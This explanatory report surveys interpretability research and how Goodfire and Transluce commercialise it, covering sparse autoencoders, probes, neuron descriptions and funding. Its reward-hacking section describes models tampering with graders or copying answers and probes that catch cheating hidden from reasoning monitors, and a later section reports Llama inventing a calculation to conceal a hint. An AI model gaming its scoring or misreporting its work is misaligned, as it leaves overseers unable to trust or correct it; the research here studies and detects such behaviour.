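# Goodfire, Transluce and the commercialization of interpretability research

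## What interpretability is, and how Goodfire and Transluce began

Interpretability is the study of how a neural network's internal computations produce its outputs. One branch, mechanistic interpretability, tries to reverse-engineer those computations. Elhage and colleagues (2021) compared this to a programmer trying to turn a compiled program back into human-readable source code, in a definition quoted by the pseudonymous blogger testingthewaters in *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (2026).

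Much of the early work on interpretability came from universities and the research teams of large AI developers. Since 2024, Goodfire and Transluce have pursued it outside those developers. Goodfire is a venture-funded company that sells interpretability, while Transluce is a nonprofit that builds public tools for examining AI systems. In November 2026, agreements with OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, brought both inside that company to study its models.

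### Why a trained network is hard to read

A neural network is a long chain of arithmetic. A language model turns each piece of text into a list of numbers, passes the list through dozens of layers, and ends with a probability for every possible next word. Each layer multiplies its input by numbers called weights, and a large model has billions of them. An algorithm, not a programmer, sets the weights. It starts with random values and adjusts them, example after example, to make the predictions slightly better. The finished model may answer legal questions well, but an engineer who opens it finds only numbers, without the comments and variable names that help explain ordinary code.

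Interpretability researchers often use three terms. A *neuron* is a hidden unit in one of a neural network's layers. It multiplies each of its inputs by a weight, adds up the results, and passes the total through a simple function. An *activation* is the number, or list of numbers, that a part of the network produces while it processes an input. Activations change with every word, while weights stay fixed after training. A *feature* is a pattern of activations that corresponds to a recognisable concept, such as the French language or a dog's ear.

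Early studies suggested that neurons don't each stand for one feature, which makes a network harder to read. A neuron in InceptionV1, an early image-recognition model, responded both to cat faces and to the fronts of cars, and researchers called such neurons polysemantic. The leading explanation was superposition, the hypothesis that a network stores more features than it has neurons by giving each feature its own direction, meaning a particular mix of many neurons. A single neuron then takes part in many unrelated features, but the overlaps do little harm because only a few features are present in any one input.

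### Three basic tools

Suppose a toy model has two neurons and has learned three features, each with its own direction:

- cooking: d₁ = (1, 0)
- medicine: d₂ = (−0.6, 0.8)
- law: d₃ = (−0.6, −0.8)

For the word "surgeon", the model produces the activation x = (−1.2, 1.6). The first neuron alone is not enough to identify the word's topic, because it is negative for both medicine and law.

A *sparse autoencoder* (SAE) is a second network that researchers train to rewrite a model's activations as a combination of a few features from a large learned dictionary:

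f = max(0, Ex + b), and x ≈ f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + f₃d₃ + …

Here f lists how strongly each feature is present, E and b are numbers that the autoencoder learns, and the maximum replaces every negative score with zero. Training rewards accurate reconstruction and penalises the use of many features at once. In the toy model, suppose b is zero and E compares x with each direction by multiplying the matching numbers and adding the results. The scores are −1.2 for cooking, 2 for medicine and −0.56 for law. So f = (0, 2, 0), and twice the medicine direction gives back (−1.2, 1.6) exactly. Real autoencoders handle thousands of neurons, and their reconstructions are approximate. They also do not name the features, so a person or another AI model has to read the texts where the second feature is strong and infer that it stands for medicine.

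*Steering* changes a model's behaviour by adding to or altering its activations while it runs. In its simplest form it adds a multiple of a feature's direction:

x′ = x + αd

With α = −1 and the medicine direction, x becomes (−0.6, 0.8), and the strength of medicine falls from 2 to 1. The later layers then work from the altered numbers, so the output text may have less to do with medicine. Such changes can easily have side effects. Adding three times the law direction to the original x raises the score for law to 2.44, but it also lowers the score for medicine from 2 to 1.16, because the two directions overlap. Neurons already perform a similar operation. Shone and Dunlap (2026) explain in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* that each neuron adds a fixed list of numbers, scaled by its activation, to the running total that passes from layer to layer.

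A *probe* is a small classifier that reads a model's activations to detect a property, such as whether a statement is invented. A linear probe takes a weighted sum of the activations and converts it into a probability:

p = 1 / (1 + e^−(w·x + c))

Researchers find w and c by fitting them to labelled examples. Suppose they label passages by whether they contain medical advice, and the fit gives w = (−1, 1) and c = −1.8. For the original x, the weighted sum is 2.8, and adding c gives 1, which corresponds to a probability of 0.73. For the activation with medicine turned down, the probability is 0.40. A probe that works well shows that the information is present in the activations, but not that the model uses it. One way to check is steering, in which a researcher changes the activation and sees whether the output changes too.

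### A challenge to superposition

The case for sparse autoencoders depends heavily on superposition, the idea that networks pack their features together, which would mean the features must be separated before they can be studied. In October 2026 Nick Cammarata, a Goodfire researcher who had earlier studied individual neurons at OpenAI, argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that the field had misread its founding evidence. He attributes the apparent mixing of features to flaws in InceptionV1's architecture and to weak tools. The first studies found almost no interpretable neurons in the model's last layer. With ordinary improvements to the architecture, and the same size and training data, he reports that 99 to 100% of the neurons in that layer are easy to interpret. He now thinks the neuron that seemed to respond to both cats and cars responds to a V shape they share, according to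 *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* (2026), a news report that draws on an interview in MIT Technology Review.

InceptionV1 classifies images, so the result does not settle the matter for language models, where the evidence is newer. *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (2026), by Cammarata's Goodfire colleagues Tigges, Kowal and others, found that neurons in language models are sparse and that short descriptions can capture what they do. According to testingthewaters's summary, removing the weakest 92% of neuron activations in one type of model raised its prediction error by only 2.9%. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (2026), by Shone and Dunlap, came from a fellowship programme at Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models. It similarly found that a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about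 1% or fewer of the cases sampled. The same neuron can still serve unrelated subjects at different moments. One neuron in the study promotes the name "John" both for John the Ripper, a password-cracking tool, and for the author of the fourth Gospel.

Christopher Potts of Stanford University called Cammarata's essay little more than a hunch. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit that works on AI safety theory, wrote that researchers understand less than 0.01% of the inner workings of the best models. testingthewaters asked which texts Goodfire had used, since an explanation that holds on ordinary prose might fail on nonsense, malicious prompts or patterns new to the model.

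This argument weakens the case for sparse autoencoders most. Steering and probes work on directions in the activations, whether or not those directions line up with single neurons. In Shone and Dunlap's tests, neurons chosen without extra training steered models about as well as trained methods did, but they usually detected harmful text less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples.

### Goodfire

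Cammarata, who now works for Goodfire, was an early supporter of the company. In August 2024, he said in its first funding announcement, *Goodfire raises $7M seed* (Deng, 2024), that there was a "critical gap" between frontier research and the practical use of interpretability, and that Goodfire's team was the best one to bridge it. Eric Ho, Dan Balsam and Tom McGrath had founded Goodfire in San Francisco that year. Ho, the chief executive, had founded RippleMatch, a recruiting startup where Balsam, now Goodfire's chief technology officer, was the founding engineer. McGrath, the chief scientist, had started the mechanistic interpretability team at DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory.

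Goodfire describes itself as a public benefit corporation. This is a for-profit company that can pay dividends and be sold by its shareholders, but its directors have an additional duty. In Delaware, where most American startups with venture capital incorporate, the company's charter must name at least one specific public benefit. The directors must balance that benefit against the shareholders' financial interests and the interests of other people whom the company's conduct affects. The company must report to its shareholders on its progress at least every two years, but Delaware does not require it to publish the report. Only shareholders who together hold at least 2% of the shares can sue to enforce the directors' balancing duty. Details differ in other states. Goodfire states its purpose as advancing "humanity's understanding of advanced AI systems".

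Goodfire has announced three rounds of investment totaling $207 million. Lightspeed Venture Partners led the $7 million seed round in August 2024. Menlo Ventures led the $50 million Series A in April 2025, and Anthropic also invested. The Series A was partly to fund the development of Ember, Goodfire's platform for inspecting and editing models. In Goodfire's *Announcing Our $50M Series A to Advance AI Interpretability Research*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called mechanistic interpretability "among the best bets" for making models understandable and steerable.

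Anthropic's investment in Goodfire was its first direct investment in another company, according to Menlo Ventures' *Leading Goodfire’s $50M Series A to Interpret How AI Models Think*. The technology news site The Information had reported much the same on 17 April 2025, as PYMNTS's *Anthropic-Backed Goodfire Raises $50 Million to Access AI’s ‘Internal Thoughts’* noted. Menlo was in a position to know because it led the round and runs the Anthology Fund for AI startups jointly with Anthropic. That fund had already invested in Goodfire at the seed stage, so "direct" distinguishes Anthropic's own investment from the earlier one through the fund.

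The size of Anthropic's investment is much less certain, because neither Goodfire nor Menlo gave a figure. AIM Research's *If AI Writes All the Code Then Why Did Anthropic Invest* put it at $1 million but said the money came through the Anthology Fund. That contradicts Menlo's account, and the article may have conflated the two investments. If $1 million is right, Anthropic supplied 2% of the round. Its percentage stake in Goodfire is not public and can't be calculated from the announcements, which give no valuation for the Series A.

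SiliconANGLE's *Goodfire raises $150M in funding to enhance its AI interpretability platform* (2026) dates the company's Series B to 5 February 2026. The round, led by B Capital, raised $150 million at a valuation of $1.25 billion. If that valuation includes the new money, the investors bought 12% of the company. Goodfire's *Understanding, Learning From, and Designing AI* names nine participants, including Salesforce Ventures and Eric Schmidt, the former chief executive of Google. Anthropic is not named, but the list ends with "and others", so it may still have invested again. The valuation already looks dated, since The Information's *OpenAI Explored $5 Billion–Plus Acquisition of Startup That Decodes How AI ‘Thinks’* reported that OpenAI had explored buying the company for more than four times as much.

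### Transluce

Jacob Steinhardt and Sarah Schwettmann launched Transluce in October 2024, two months after Goodfire's seed round. Steinhardt, the chief executive, is an associate professor at the University of California, Berkeley, and a former research scientist at OpenAI, according to SCAI's *Jacob STEINHARDT* (2025), a profile on a Singapore government site. Schwettmann, the chief scientist, had worked at MIT on AI agents that carry out interpretability experiments, and had founded two nonprofits.

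In their launch letter, Transluce's founders said they were staying outside the industry because companies that build AI systems "cannot be the primary arbiters of their safety", since commercial priorities give them a conflict of interest. They wanted tools that outsiders could check and that could handle the volume of data inside a model, where neuron activations alone run to "megabytes of arbitrary floating-point numbers". They planned to release the tools as open source and apply them first to models whose weights anyone can download. They would work with AI developers and governments after the public had vetted the methods.

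Transluce is a 501(c)(3) organisation, a nonprofit exempt from tax under the section of the US tax code that covers charities. It must pursue purposes listed in the code, such as charitable, educational or scientific ones. It has no shareholders, and its surplus may not go to insiders. It may sell services and pay salaries, but it may not support candidates for office, and if it closes, its assets must go to another exempt purpose. In return, it pays no income tax on revenue from its mission, and American donors can deduct their gifts. Most such organisations must also file a public yearly return, Form 990, which shows total revenue and spending.

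Transluce reports its funding mostly in percentages. In 2025, 32% of its revenue came from unrestricted donations from the personal holdings of Anthropic employees and 6% from those of OpenAI employees, according to its *Independence and Transparency Policy*, last updated on 3 November 2026. AI developers as organisations contributed nothing that year. An undated version of its company page, *Our Purpose*, thanks two other supporters, Halcyon Futures and Schmidt Sciences, a philanthropy of Eric Schmidt and his wife Wendy. Schmidt's money has therefore gone to Transluce as a gift and to Goodfire as an investment.

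Around the end of 2025, Transluce set a target of $11 million for the year on the fundraising site Manifund and said that earned revenue made up about 20% of its funding. It has worked as a contractor to the European Union's AI Office, for example. If that 20% and the employees' 38% describe the same period, roughly two fifths of the money came from other sources. Transluce planned to spend 60% of the target on scaling up existing research, including a tenfold increase in computing, and 15% on evaluating new models and urgent risks. Governance work and new research projects would get 10% each, and overheads 5%.

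The $11 million is a goal, not a budget. In its statements, Transluce does not disclose its total revenue or spending, name the employees who donated, or say how much each foundation gave. Transluce is registered as Clarity AI Research Inc., which is the name to use when searching for its tax returns.

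## The commercial case: what Goodfire sells and how well it works

Goodfire has raised many times what Transluce hoped to raise in a year, and this difference in funding is a large part of the case for selling interpretability. In Goodfire's *On Optimism for Interpretability*, Eric Ho guessed that fewer than 150 people worldwide worked on interpretability full time, and called for "radically more investment". A company can ask investors and customers for that money, whereas a nonprofit depends mostly on gifts and grants.

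Customers also bring problems with measurable answers. An explanation of a neuron is hard to score, but a retailer that wants to keep private data from outside suppliers can count how many names get through. Ho similarly argued that because scientific models learn from measurements of the physical world, researchers can check what they find inside the models against known facts. Goodfire used the activations of Evo 2, a genomics model from the Arc Institute, to recover species' places on the tree of life, which biologists already know.

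The weak point in this argument is that customers pay for results. If a simpler method detects the private data just as well, they have little reason to pay for a deeper understanding of the model. Goodfire had this problem with its first big product.

### Ember and its withdrawal

Goodfire released Ember in December 2024. It was a hosted service that ran two of Meta's open models, Llama 3.3 70B and the smaller Llama 3.1 8B, together with sparse autoencoders. The autoencoders read the residual stream, the running total that passes from layer to layer, and split it into labelled features. Goodfire's *Quickstart* took a customer through four steps:

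1. Find a feature. The customer could search the labels, or supply two sets of texts and ask which features told them apart. A third option, Auto Steer, took a plain description of the desired behaviour and chose the features and their strengths.
2. Inspect it. Ember listed the most active features in a conversation or at a single word, such as the punchline of a joke.
3. Turn it up or down. The customer could also set conditions, for example to raise a humour feature whenever the model talked like a pirate, or to stop the answer if the pirate features rose above 0.75.
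4. Use it as a classifier. The customer exported the feature strengths and trained an ordinary classifier on them.

In one demonstration, activity in a feature for beverages triggered an extra prompt that made the model advertise Coca-Cola. Another use was to detect attempts to make the model break its safety rules and turn up its refusal feature in response. Goodfire said this made the model drastically more robust without affecting its performance or cost. As an example of the fourth step, the company sorted financial news by sentiment with a decision tree that used only three features, such as "business expansion". The tree was right 75% of the time, but the announcement gave no score for a simpler method on the same data, so it is hard to tell whether that was good.

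Ho argued for steering in Goodfire's *Feature Steering for Reliable and Expressive AI Engineering*. He said that developers can adjust a feature's strength by degrees, whereas a written instruction to be concise is more or less on or off. A company with ten groups of customers could therefore adjust a few features for each group instead of maintaining ten prompts. He accepted that steering can't teach a model new facts, which still requires further training.

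In February 2026 the company added a notice to that article: "Our SAE demo interface and API have been deprecated." The same notice appears on its *Mapping the Latent Space of Llama 3.3 70B*. Goodfire gives no reason in either, but a likely one appears in the notes to a podcast from the same month, *The First Mechanistic Interpretability Frontier Lab*. Myra Deng and Mark Bissell of Goodfire discussed why autoencoder features sometimes do worse than classifiers trained on raw activations at detecting hallucinations, harmful intent and personal data, all tasks customers might pay for.

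Researchers with enough computing power can still run the autoencoders now that Ember is no longer available. Goodfire had announced their open release in *Announcing Open-Source SAEs for Llama 3.3 70B and Llama 3.1 8B*.

### Silico

Ember offered features of two models that Goodfire had chosen, whereas its successor, Silico, is for companies that train or adapt their own models. *Build AI models the way you write software*, Goodfire's product page from May 2026, says Silico combines a workspace for training and debugging with an AI agent that plans and runs experiments on the customer's model. A customer might use it to check whether a biology model's predictions depend on real biology or on an accident of how a laboratory collected the data. Silico grew out of the "model design environment" that Goodfire described in *Our Series B* in the month it withdrew Ember.

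The research firm Verdantix lists life sciences, robotics and language models as the main fields of Silico's users. Individual researchers can download Silico for macOS, and larger customers can install it on their own infrastructure and buy consulting. Goodfire's *Silico Terms of Use* ties each customer's access to one or more order forms. This arrangement is more like specialist business software than Ember's open sign-up, and it suggests that much of the value lies in Goodfire's staff and in work on a particular model.

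### Probes for reward hacking

Goodfire's most ambitious recent safety result concerns reward hacking, in which a model earns a high score by exploiting the scoring instead of doing the task. For example, it might find the answer key or tamper with the grader. Training then rewards the cheating, so the model learns to cheat more.

Goodfire's *Models know when they’re reward hacking* (2026) covers three of the most capable open models, Kimi K3, GLM 5.2 and Qwen 3.8 Max, on three common tests for AI agents. The researchers found reward hacking in 50 to 96% of the runs, depending on the model and the test. Their examples range from copying a remembered solution word for word to reasoning about hidden tests. These are very different behaviors, and a stricter definition would presumably give lower rates.

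To find a signal for hacking inside the models, the researchers started with simple, artificial examples of code. They averaged the activations for the examples with hacking, did the same for those without, and subtracted:

d = mean(x with hacking) − mean(x without hacking)

The result is a direction, like the directions for medicine and law in the toy model. A new activation x gets the score d·x, and a high score suggests hacking. But the direction could stand for something else that differed between the two sets, such as the length of the code. To check, the researchers looked for ordinary internet text that scored highly. One passage was about manufacturers who design computers to do well on speed tests, and another was about an AI system that hid information in an image to cheat at its task. Neither is an example of hacked code, which is good evidence that the direction stands for something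 like gaming a measure. This evidence doesn't settle whether a model "knows" it is cheating, as the title puts it.

Goodfire reports that its probes catch cases of cheating that a second language model misses when it reads the first model's written reasoning, and that the probes work well beyond their training data. A developer could use them to pause a run in progress, or to find and fix broken tasks that encourage cheating.

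How useful such alarms are depends heavily on how common hacking is. If a fraction b of runs involve hacking, and a probe catches a fraction h of those while wrongly flagging a fraction f of the honest runs, then:

share of alarms that are true = hb / (hb + f(1 − b))

A probe can do very well on tests where hacking is common and still waste a lot of time on false alarms where hacking is rare. Suppose, for illustration, that 1% of 10,000 runs involve hacking, and that the probe catches 90% of the hacks and flags 1% of the honest runs. It would raise 90 true alarms and 99 false ones, so only 48% of its alarms would be true. If it flagged just 0.1% of honest runs, that share would rise to 90%. Even with the 1% false alarm rate, 99% of its alarms would be true if half the runs involved hacking, which is the lowest rate that Goodfire measured.

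The usual remedy is to use the probe as a first filter. In the example, a slower, more careful monitor would then read 189 runs instead of 10,000. Google's researchers similarly found that combining probes with a prompted language model detected misuse of Gemini models most accurately, with little compute.

Probes are cheap to run because they reuse numbers the model has already computed, without needing a second large model. Goodfire's headline figure for the saving comes from an earlier experiment on hallucinations. Its *Understand and debug your AI model* reports that each intervention cost about one ninetieth as much as it would with a language model as judge. That ratio may not hold for reward hacking, where a single run may be far longer.

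A check much simpler than a probe is sometimes enough to detect reward hacking. *Linear probes add little for verifiable reward hacking* describes a test in which a small model, Qwen2.5-0.5B, learned arithmetic from a grader with a deliberate bug. Probes detected the hacking almost perfectly, but so did simple output checks such as string matching. However, the small model learned only obvious tricks. Probes are more useful when a capable model cheats in ways that nobody thought to check for, or leaves the cheating out of its written reasoning.

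### A customer and a scientific result

Rakuten, a Japanese technology company, was one of Ember's first partners. It uses a Goodfire filter to find personal data in text before sending it to outside AI providers. *The First Mechanistic Interpretability Frontier Lab* reports that the filter has to judge text piece by piece, in both English and Japanese, and that the pieces a model reads often don't line up with names or addresses. It also reports that Goodfire could not train on real customers' data, so it trained the filter on artificial examples. That is the main technical risk, because a classifier can easily learn the habits of whoever invented the examples. It also makes the deployment a better test of interpretability than a demonstration on public data.

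The scientific work follows the same pattern, except that the aim is to learn something from the model. In January 2026 Goodfire and Prima Mente, a company that builds AI models for brain disease, reported a possible new kind of biomarker for Alzheimer's disease. Prima Mente's model, Pleiades, reads fragments of DNA in the blood. When Goodfire's researchers examined how it told patients from healthy people, they found that it relied heavily on the lengths of the fragments. They then built a much simpler classifier around fragment length, and it also worked on a separate group of people.

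The second group matters because fragment lengths can depend on how a clinic stores and handles blood, and a model could learn those differences instead of the disease. Success on new people makes that less likely. It would take larger studies that follow patients over time to show that a test based on fragment length would help doctors. The result also doesn't explain why the disease would change the fragments. For now, it is a promising hypothesis that interpretability helped produce, and laboratories can test it without the AI model.

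Goodfire's second result of this type is in materials science. The company says a model that generates candidate materials produced about 30% more viable ones with the desired properties when it received feedback from its own internals.

### Sparse autoencoders against simpler methods

Google DeepMind's interpretability team found before Goodfire did that sparse autoencoders could disappoint in practice. In March 2025 it published negative results on detecting harmful intent in users' prompts, a task close to Goodfire's business. A linear probe on raw activations was almost perfect, even on kinds of prompt that were not in its training data. Probes limited to a few autoencoder features fitted the training examples but did worse on unfamiliar prompts. Training the autoencoders on chat data closed only about half of the gap. The team made basic research on autoencoders a lower priority and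 suggested that the field had invested too much in them, although it kept them as one tool among others.

Steering, Ember's main selling point, did no better on AxBench, a 2025 public benchmark that compares ways of steering models and detecting concepts. Sparse autoencoders do worse there than even simple baselines, according to *Methodological disaster zone*, a commentary on a Stanford University site. Prompting steered models best on AxBench. This weakens Ho's argument that steering works where prompting falls short but doesn't fully refute it, since a dial may still suit some products better than written instructions.

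One reason for these failures is that an autoencoder loses information when it reconstructs an activation. *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform* (2024) estimates that replacing the activations at one layer with an autoencoder's version of them usually makes a model predict text no better than one trained with less than a tenth of the computing power. A probe on the raw activations avoids this loss. It is also trained on labelled examples of exactly what it should detect, while an autoencoder is trained without knowledge of which features will matter.

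The best argument for keeping autoencoders is that, unlike probes, they need no labels, so they can find features that nobody thought to look for. This is useful when a researcher wants to know what a biology model has learned or what has gone wrong in a chatbot. Ho put much of his hope in methods of this kind, which improve with more computing power and let the model's own structure emerge.

Goodfire's products now reflect both sides. Ember, which relied entirely on sparse autoencoders, is no longer offered. The monitors for reward hacking are probes on activations. The Rakuten filter combines the two approaches, using what Goodfire described in 2025 as "SAE probes", which are classifiers that read an autoencoder's features. Silico does not depend on any single technique. On its product page, Goodfire promises to break a customer's model into interpretable features, which both autoencoders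 and newer methods can do.

### The case for neurons

Goodfire's newest argument, that most neurons are readable as they are, has attracted commercial interest. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, was particularly interested in Nick Cammarata's work on neurons during OpenAI's talks with Goodfire about an acquisition or partnership, according to The Information's *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman’s Eye*.

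In 2023, a project that Cammarata had started at OpenAI could interpret only about 1.7% of a language model's neurons, even by its most generous measure. He now counts the positive and negative sides of a neuron's activation as separate "poles", and estimates that roughly 90% of the poles in Qwen3-32B, a more recent open model, have one main job. Another 7% have two related jobs, and he does not yet understand the remaining 2 to 4%.

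Cammarata credits better tools and newer models, but he also changed what counts as a single job. He argues that neurons grow like branches. One neuron began by detecting the letters "iy", then grew to detect "diy", and finally "do it yourself", which does not contain "iy". A researcher who watches the neuron grow can see how these parts connect, even if they look like a random mixture in the finished neuron. The risk is that a patient researcher can find a connection between almost any two things. Cammarata acknowledges that the percentages depend on how he defines "one thing" and how many weak activations he includes, and he calls the essay a working hypothesis.

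In the companion paper, Tigges and colleagues ran stricter tests of the idea on Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a model in which each layer sends each piece of text to a few specialised sub-networks, called experts. The first test measured how many neurons matter at any one moment. They kept only the strongest 320 of the 4,096 neurons in the chosen experts and set the rest to zero, which produced the 2.9% rise in prediction error.

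A small percentage rise in prediction error can mean a lot of damage to a model, as Bushnaq pointed out about autoencoders. If prediction error is proportional to training computing power raised to the power of −0.05, a typical estimate for language models, a 2.9% rise is equivalent to training the model with about 56% of the original computing power. This loss is much smaller than the one Bushnaq estimated for inserting a single autoencoder.

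In the second test, Tigges and colleagues traced which earlier neurons drive a given neuron and which later ones use its output, then grouped these connections into "modes". Most neurons had one mode, or one that mattered far more than the rest. In the third test, AI agents experimented on neurons and described each one in a few words. A separate model, given only the description, predicted with 95% accuracy whether a passage would activate the neuron. This test was easy because the passages used for comparison were random text. For example, the description of a Colorado neuron would only need to separate passages about Colorado from ones about cooking or football, which is easier than separating them from passages about Utah.

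In the harder task of simulation, the researchers switched a neuron off, had the second model guess its activations word by word, and used the guesses in its place. At high activations, this repaired 73% of the repairable damage. The agents also wrote texts that activated neurons more strongly than anything in a collection of 10 billion pieces of text, which would be difficult with a merely plausible description.

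inneratom-ai (2026) challenged the sparsity result in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, noting that it came from a single model and repeating the measurement on 23 open ones. The study held the rise in error at 2.9% and measured how many neurons each model needed to stay within that limit. In the Gemma 3 family, the share fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, still well above the 7.8% that Goodfire kept. Because larger models have many more neurons, the number needed for each piece of text nevertheless rose about twentyfold. A researcher who wants to follow a model's reasoning has to read every neuron that matters, so larger models are harder to follow, even if each neuron is clear.

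Cammarata says he found similar results in models with trillions of parameters, such as Kimi K3. That answers the worry that only small models have readable neurons, but not inneratom-ai's objection about how many neurons a researcher must read at once.

Linda Linsefors accepts part of Goodfire's argument. In *I don’t expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons* (2026), she argues that overlapping features everywhere in a network would cause too much interference, so MLP neurons probably do not overlap them. She does expect overlap in the residual stream, where saving space matters more. If she is right, the sparse autoencoders behind Ember would not be redundant, because they read the residual stream.

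How researchers describe neurons also matters. Shone and Dunlap looked at what each neuron adds to the output as well as what activates it. A 2024 Transluce project had already produced an automated description of the neuron that promotes "John", but it did not mention the name. Shone and Dunlap also found that changing a single fact usually takes many neurons, although most of them represent related ideas. In their second article, neurons helped an auditor find hidden behaviours that further training had put into a model. Neurons also helped them show that most of the methods they tested for making a model forget dangerous knowledge seem only to hide it.

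## The nonprofit case: Transluce's public tools for examining AI models

Goodfire's customers use interpretability on models they train or run themselves. Transluce's founders were more concerned with outsiders, who depend on a developer's own account of its model. They argued in their launch letter that the way society decides whether a model is safe to release "must be a matter of public conversation", so they insisted on open tools. To make these tools work at scale, Transluce wanted AI agents to do most of the checking, because no team of people can read every activation or try every prompt.

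A commenter on the letter warned that developers would tune their models to any measure that Transluce published, whereas an evaluator that runs its test as a service can at least count a developer's attempts to pass. The founders' case for openness makes sense only if outside scrutiny improves the tools more than this gaming weakens them. That is plausible for a method such as describing neurons, where secrecy would mostly keep mistakes from being found, but less so for a fixed test with a passing score.

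### Automated neuron descriptions

One of Transluce's first projects was to describe every neuron in a language model, which would take people many years by hand. OpenAI's *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, Cammarata's 2023 project, had used GPT-4 to describe the neurons of GPT-2, a much smaller model, and to score the descriptions. Choi, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Automatic Neuron Description*, adapted the method to all 458,752 neurons of Meta's Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. For each neuron, they took four steps:

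1. Collect the texts that excite the neuron. The researchers searched a million chat conversations and 10 billion words and word pieces of web text for the excerpts with the highest activations. They did the same for the lowest, because these neurons can also take negative values. One neuron was positive for the east coast of the United States and negative for the west.
2. Propose descriptions. An "explainer" model received 10 to 20 of the excerpts, with the most active words highlighted, and wrote 25 candidate descriptions.
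3. Predict the activations. A "simulator" model received one description and some new excerpts, and guessed the neuron's activation at each word on a scale from 0 to 10.
4. Keep the description whose predictions matched the real activations best.

Suppose a neuron has the activations below on four words, and the explainer has proposed two descriptions:

| Word | Real activation | Prediction from "medical words" | Prediction from "people's jobs" |
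|---|---|---|---|
| surgeon | 8 | 9 | 8 |
| lawyer | 0 | 0 | 8 |
| wound | 6 | 7 | 0 |
| table | 2 | 0 | 0 |

The score is the correlation between the real activations a and the predictions p, where ā and p̄ are their averages:

r = Σ(aᵢ − ā)(pᵢ − p̄) / √(Σ(aᵢ − ā)² × Σ(pᵢ − p̄)²)

For "medical words" this gives 50 / √(40 × 66), or 0.97. For "people's jobs" the top of the fraction is zero, so the score is zero. Both descriptions fit "surgeon", the neuron's strongest word, so their scores differ only because of how they fit the other words.

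Choi and colleagues compared the automated descriptions with a human expert's on 100 random neurons. The expert saw the same excerpts and could revise each description after seeing its score. The automated descriptions averaged 0.61 against the expert's 0.55 and scored higher on 75 of the 100 neurons. The researchers had trained the simulator on machine-written descriptions, which might have favoured that style, so they repeated the comparison with an ordinary model as simulator. The automated descriptions' lead shrank, with averages of 0.38 against 0.34.

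The machine's lead over the expert is therefore fairly solid, but neither explained the neurons very well. A correlation of 0.61 means the predictions account for about 37% of the variation in the activations, and a correlation of 0.38 means they account for about 14%. The test was also lenient, because it used 20 of each neuron's strongest excerpts and five random ones. Like Goodfire's test of the Colorado neuron, it therefore contained few near misses.

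The case for automation rests more on cost and time. The whole job cost about $21,000, or 4.6 cents per neuron. The expert took 3.6 minutes to describe one side of a neuron, positive or negative. At that pace, describing one side of every neuron would take about 27,500 hours, or 14 years of full-time work.

Transluce used the descriptions to build Monitor, an interface that groups the neurons behind a model's answer by topic and lets the user turn them down. Llama often answered that 9.11 is greater than 9.9, and Monitor's users found that neurons related to dates were partly responsible. Suppressing those neurons corrected the answer. Another commenter on the launch letter reported that Llama had answered that the word "berry" contains no letter r. Monitor showed active neurons for Indian cities and currency, where "Rs" stands for rupees, and turning those neurons down changed the answer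 to two. These are single anecdotes, and the same change could make other answers worse. But they are better evidence than a description that only fits the texts that most activate a neuron, because changing the neurons changed the answer.

The 2024 neuron descriptions are now mainly of historical interest. Choi and colleagues chose neurons partly to avoid the expense of training sparse autoencoders. Transluce published *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* in November 2025, a year before Goodfire also argued for using neurons. Goodfire's agents now run experiments on a neuron before describing it, as MAIA, one of Schwettmann's projects at MIT, had already done. According to Bau Lab's *Automated Interpretability*, a MAIA agent proposes inputs, looks at the resulting activations and uses them to design its next experiment.

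### Predictive Concept Decoders

Even a perfect list of active neurons leaves a person to work out what the model is going to do. Huang, Choi and colleagues (2025), in *Predictive Concept Decoders*, trained a system to answer such questions directly. It has two parts. An encoder compresses the model's activations into a short list of concepts, and a decoder uses that list to answer a question in plain English. The encoder computes

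a′ = W₂ · TopK(W₁a + b)

W₁ contains one direction for each concept, b is a list of learned adjustments, and TopK sets all but the k highest scores to zero. W₂ turns the remaining scores back into activations that the decoder can use. In the earlier toy model, "surgeon" scored highest for medicine, so with k = 1 only the medicine score would be kept. The real encoder keeps 16 of 32,768 concepts for each word or word piece.

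The encoder doesn't receive the question, so it has to produce a list of concepts that is useful for many different questions. The decoder answers using this list instead of the original activations, so a researcher can trace its answer to a few concepts and inspect them.

Most of the training needs no labels. The researchers cut web text into three consecutive pieces and ran Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on the first two. The encoder compressed the activations from the middle piece, and the decoder, a copy of Llama with some extra trainable weights, was trained to predict the third. The researchers then froze the encoder and trained the decoder on questions about what Llama had inferred about a user, such as the user's job or marital status. The decoder eventually did about as well on gender and age, two traits left out of this training, as LatentQA, a similar system that receives the full activations.

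The most interesting tests cover what the model doesn't report. In one, the researchers asked Llama for 50 large prime numbers and gave it each answer as a "top-secret shortcut". When they asked whether it had used a shortcut, Llama tended to make up a clever calculation. The decoder was much more likely to reveal the hint. Another test used three kinds of jailbreak, which are prompts that trick a model into breaking its safety rules. On one kind, the decoder recognised the harmful action in 50% of cases, while every other method stayed below 30%. These figures somewhat overstate how well all the methods perform, because the researchers tried three wordings of the question and kept the best one for each method.

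The short list of concepts makes the system easier to check but can also make it less accurate. The decoder was best at revealing the secret hints when the researchers removed the list and gave the decoder the full activations. This change more than tripled its success rate on the most complicated kind of jailbreak. More training narrowed the gap in several tests, but the concepts stopped becoming much easier to interpret after about 100 million words and word pieces. At that scale, sparse autoencoders with 50 active features produced more interpretable concepts. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that standard autoencoders may still be the best dictionary of concepts, which favours the method Goodfire had stopped offering through Ember.

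The decoder's answers can also be plausible without being right. Llama usually explains its refusal of a harmful request by citing the user's safety. But when the researchers asked the decoder whether Llama was more concerned about the user or itself, it mentioned legal liability about half the time. In 48 of 50 such requests, one of the strongest concepts had a description mentioning legal contexts, which Huang and colleagues count as independent support. However, the same description mentions full stops and references to future events, so the concept may be active in many prompts unrelated to liability. The researchers would need to compare these requests with harmless ones to find out.

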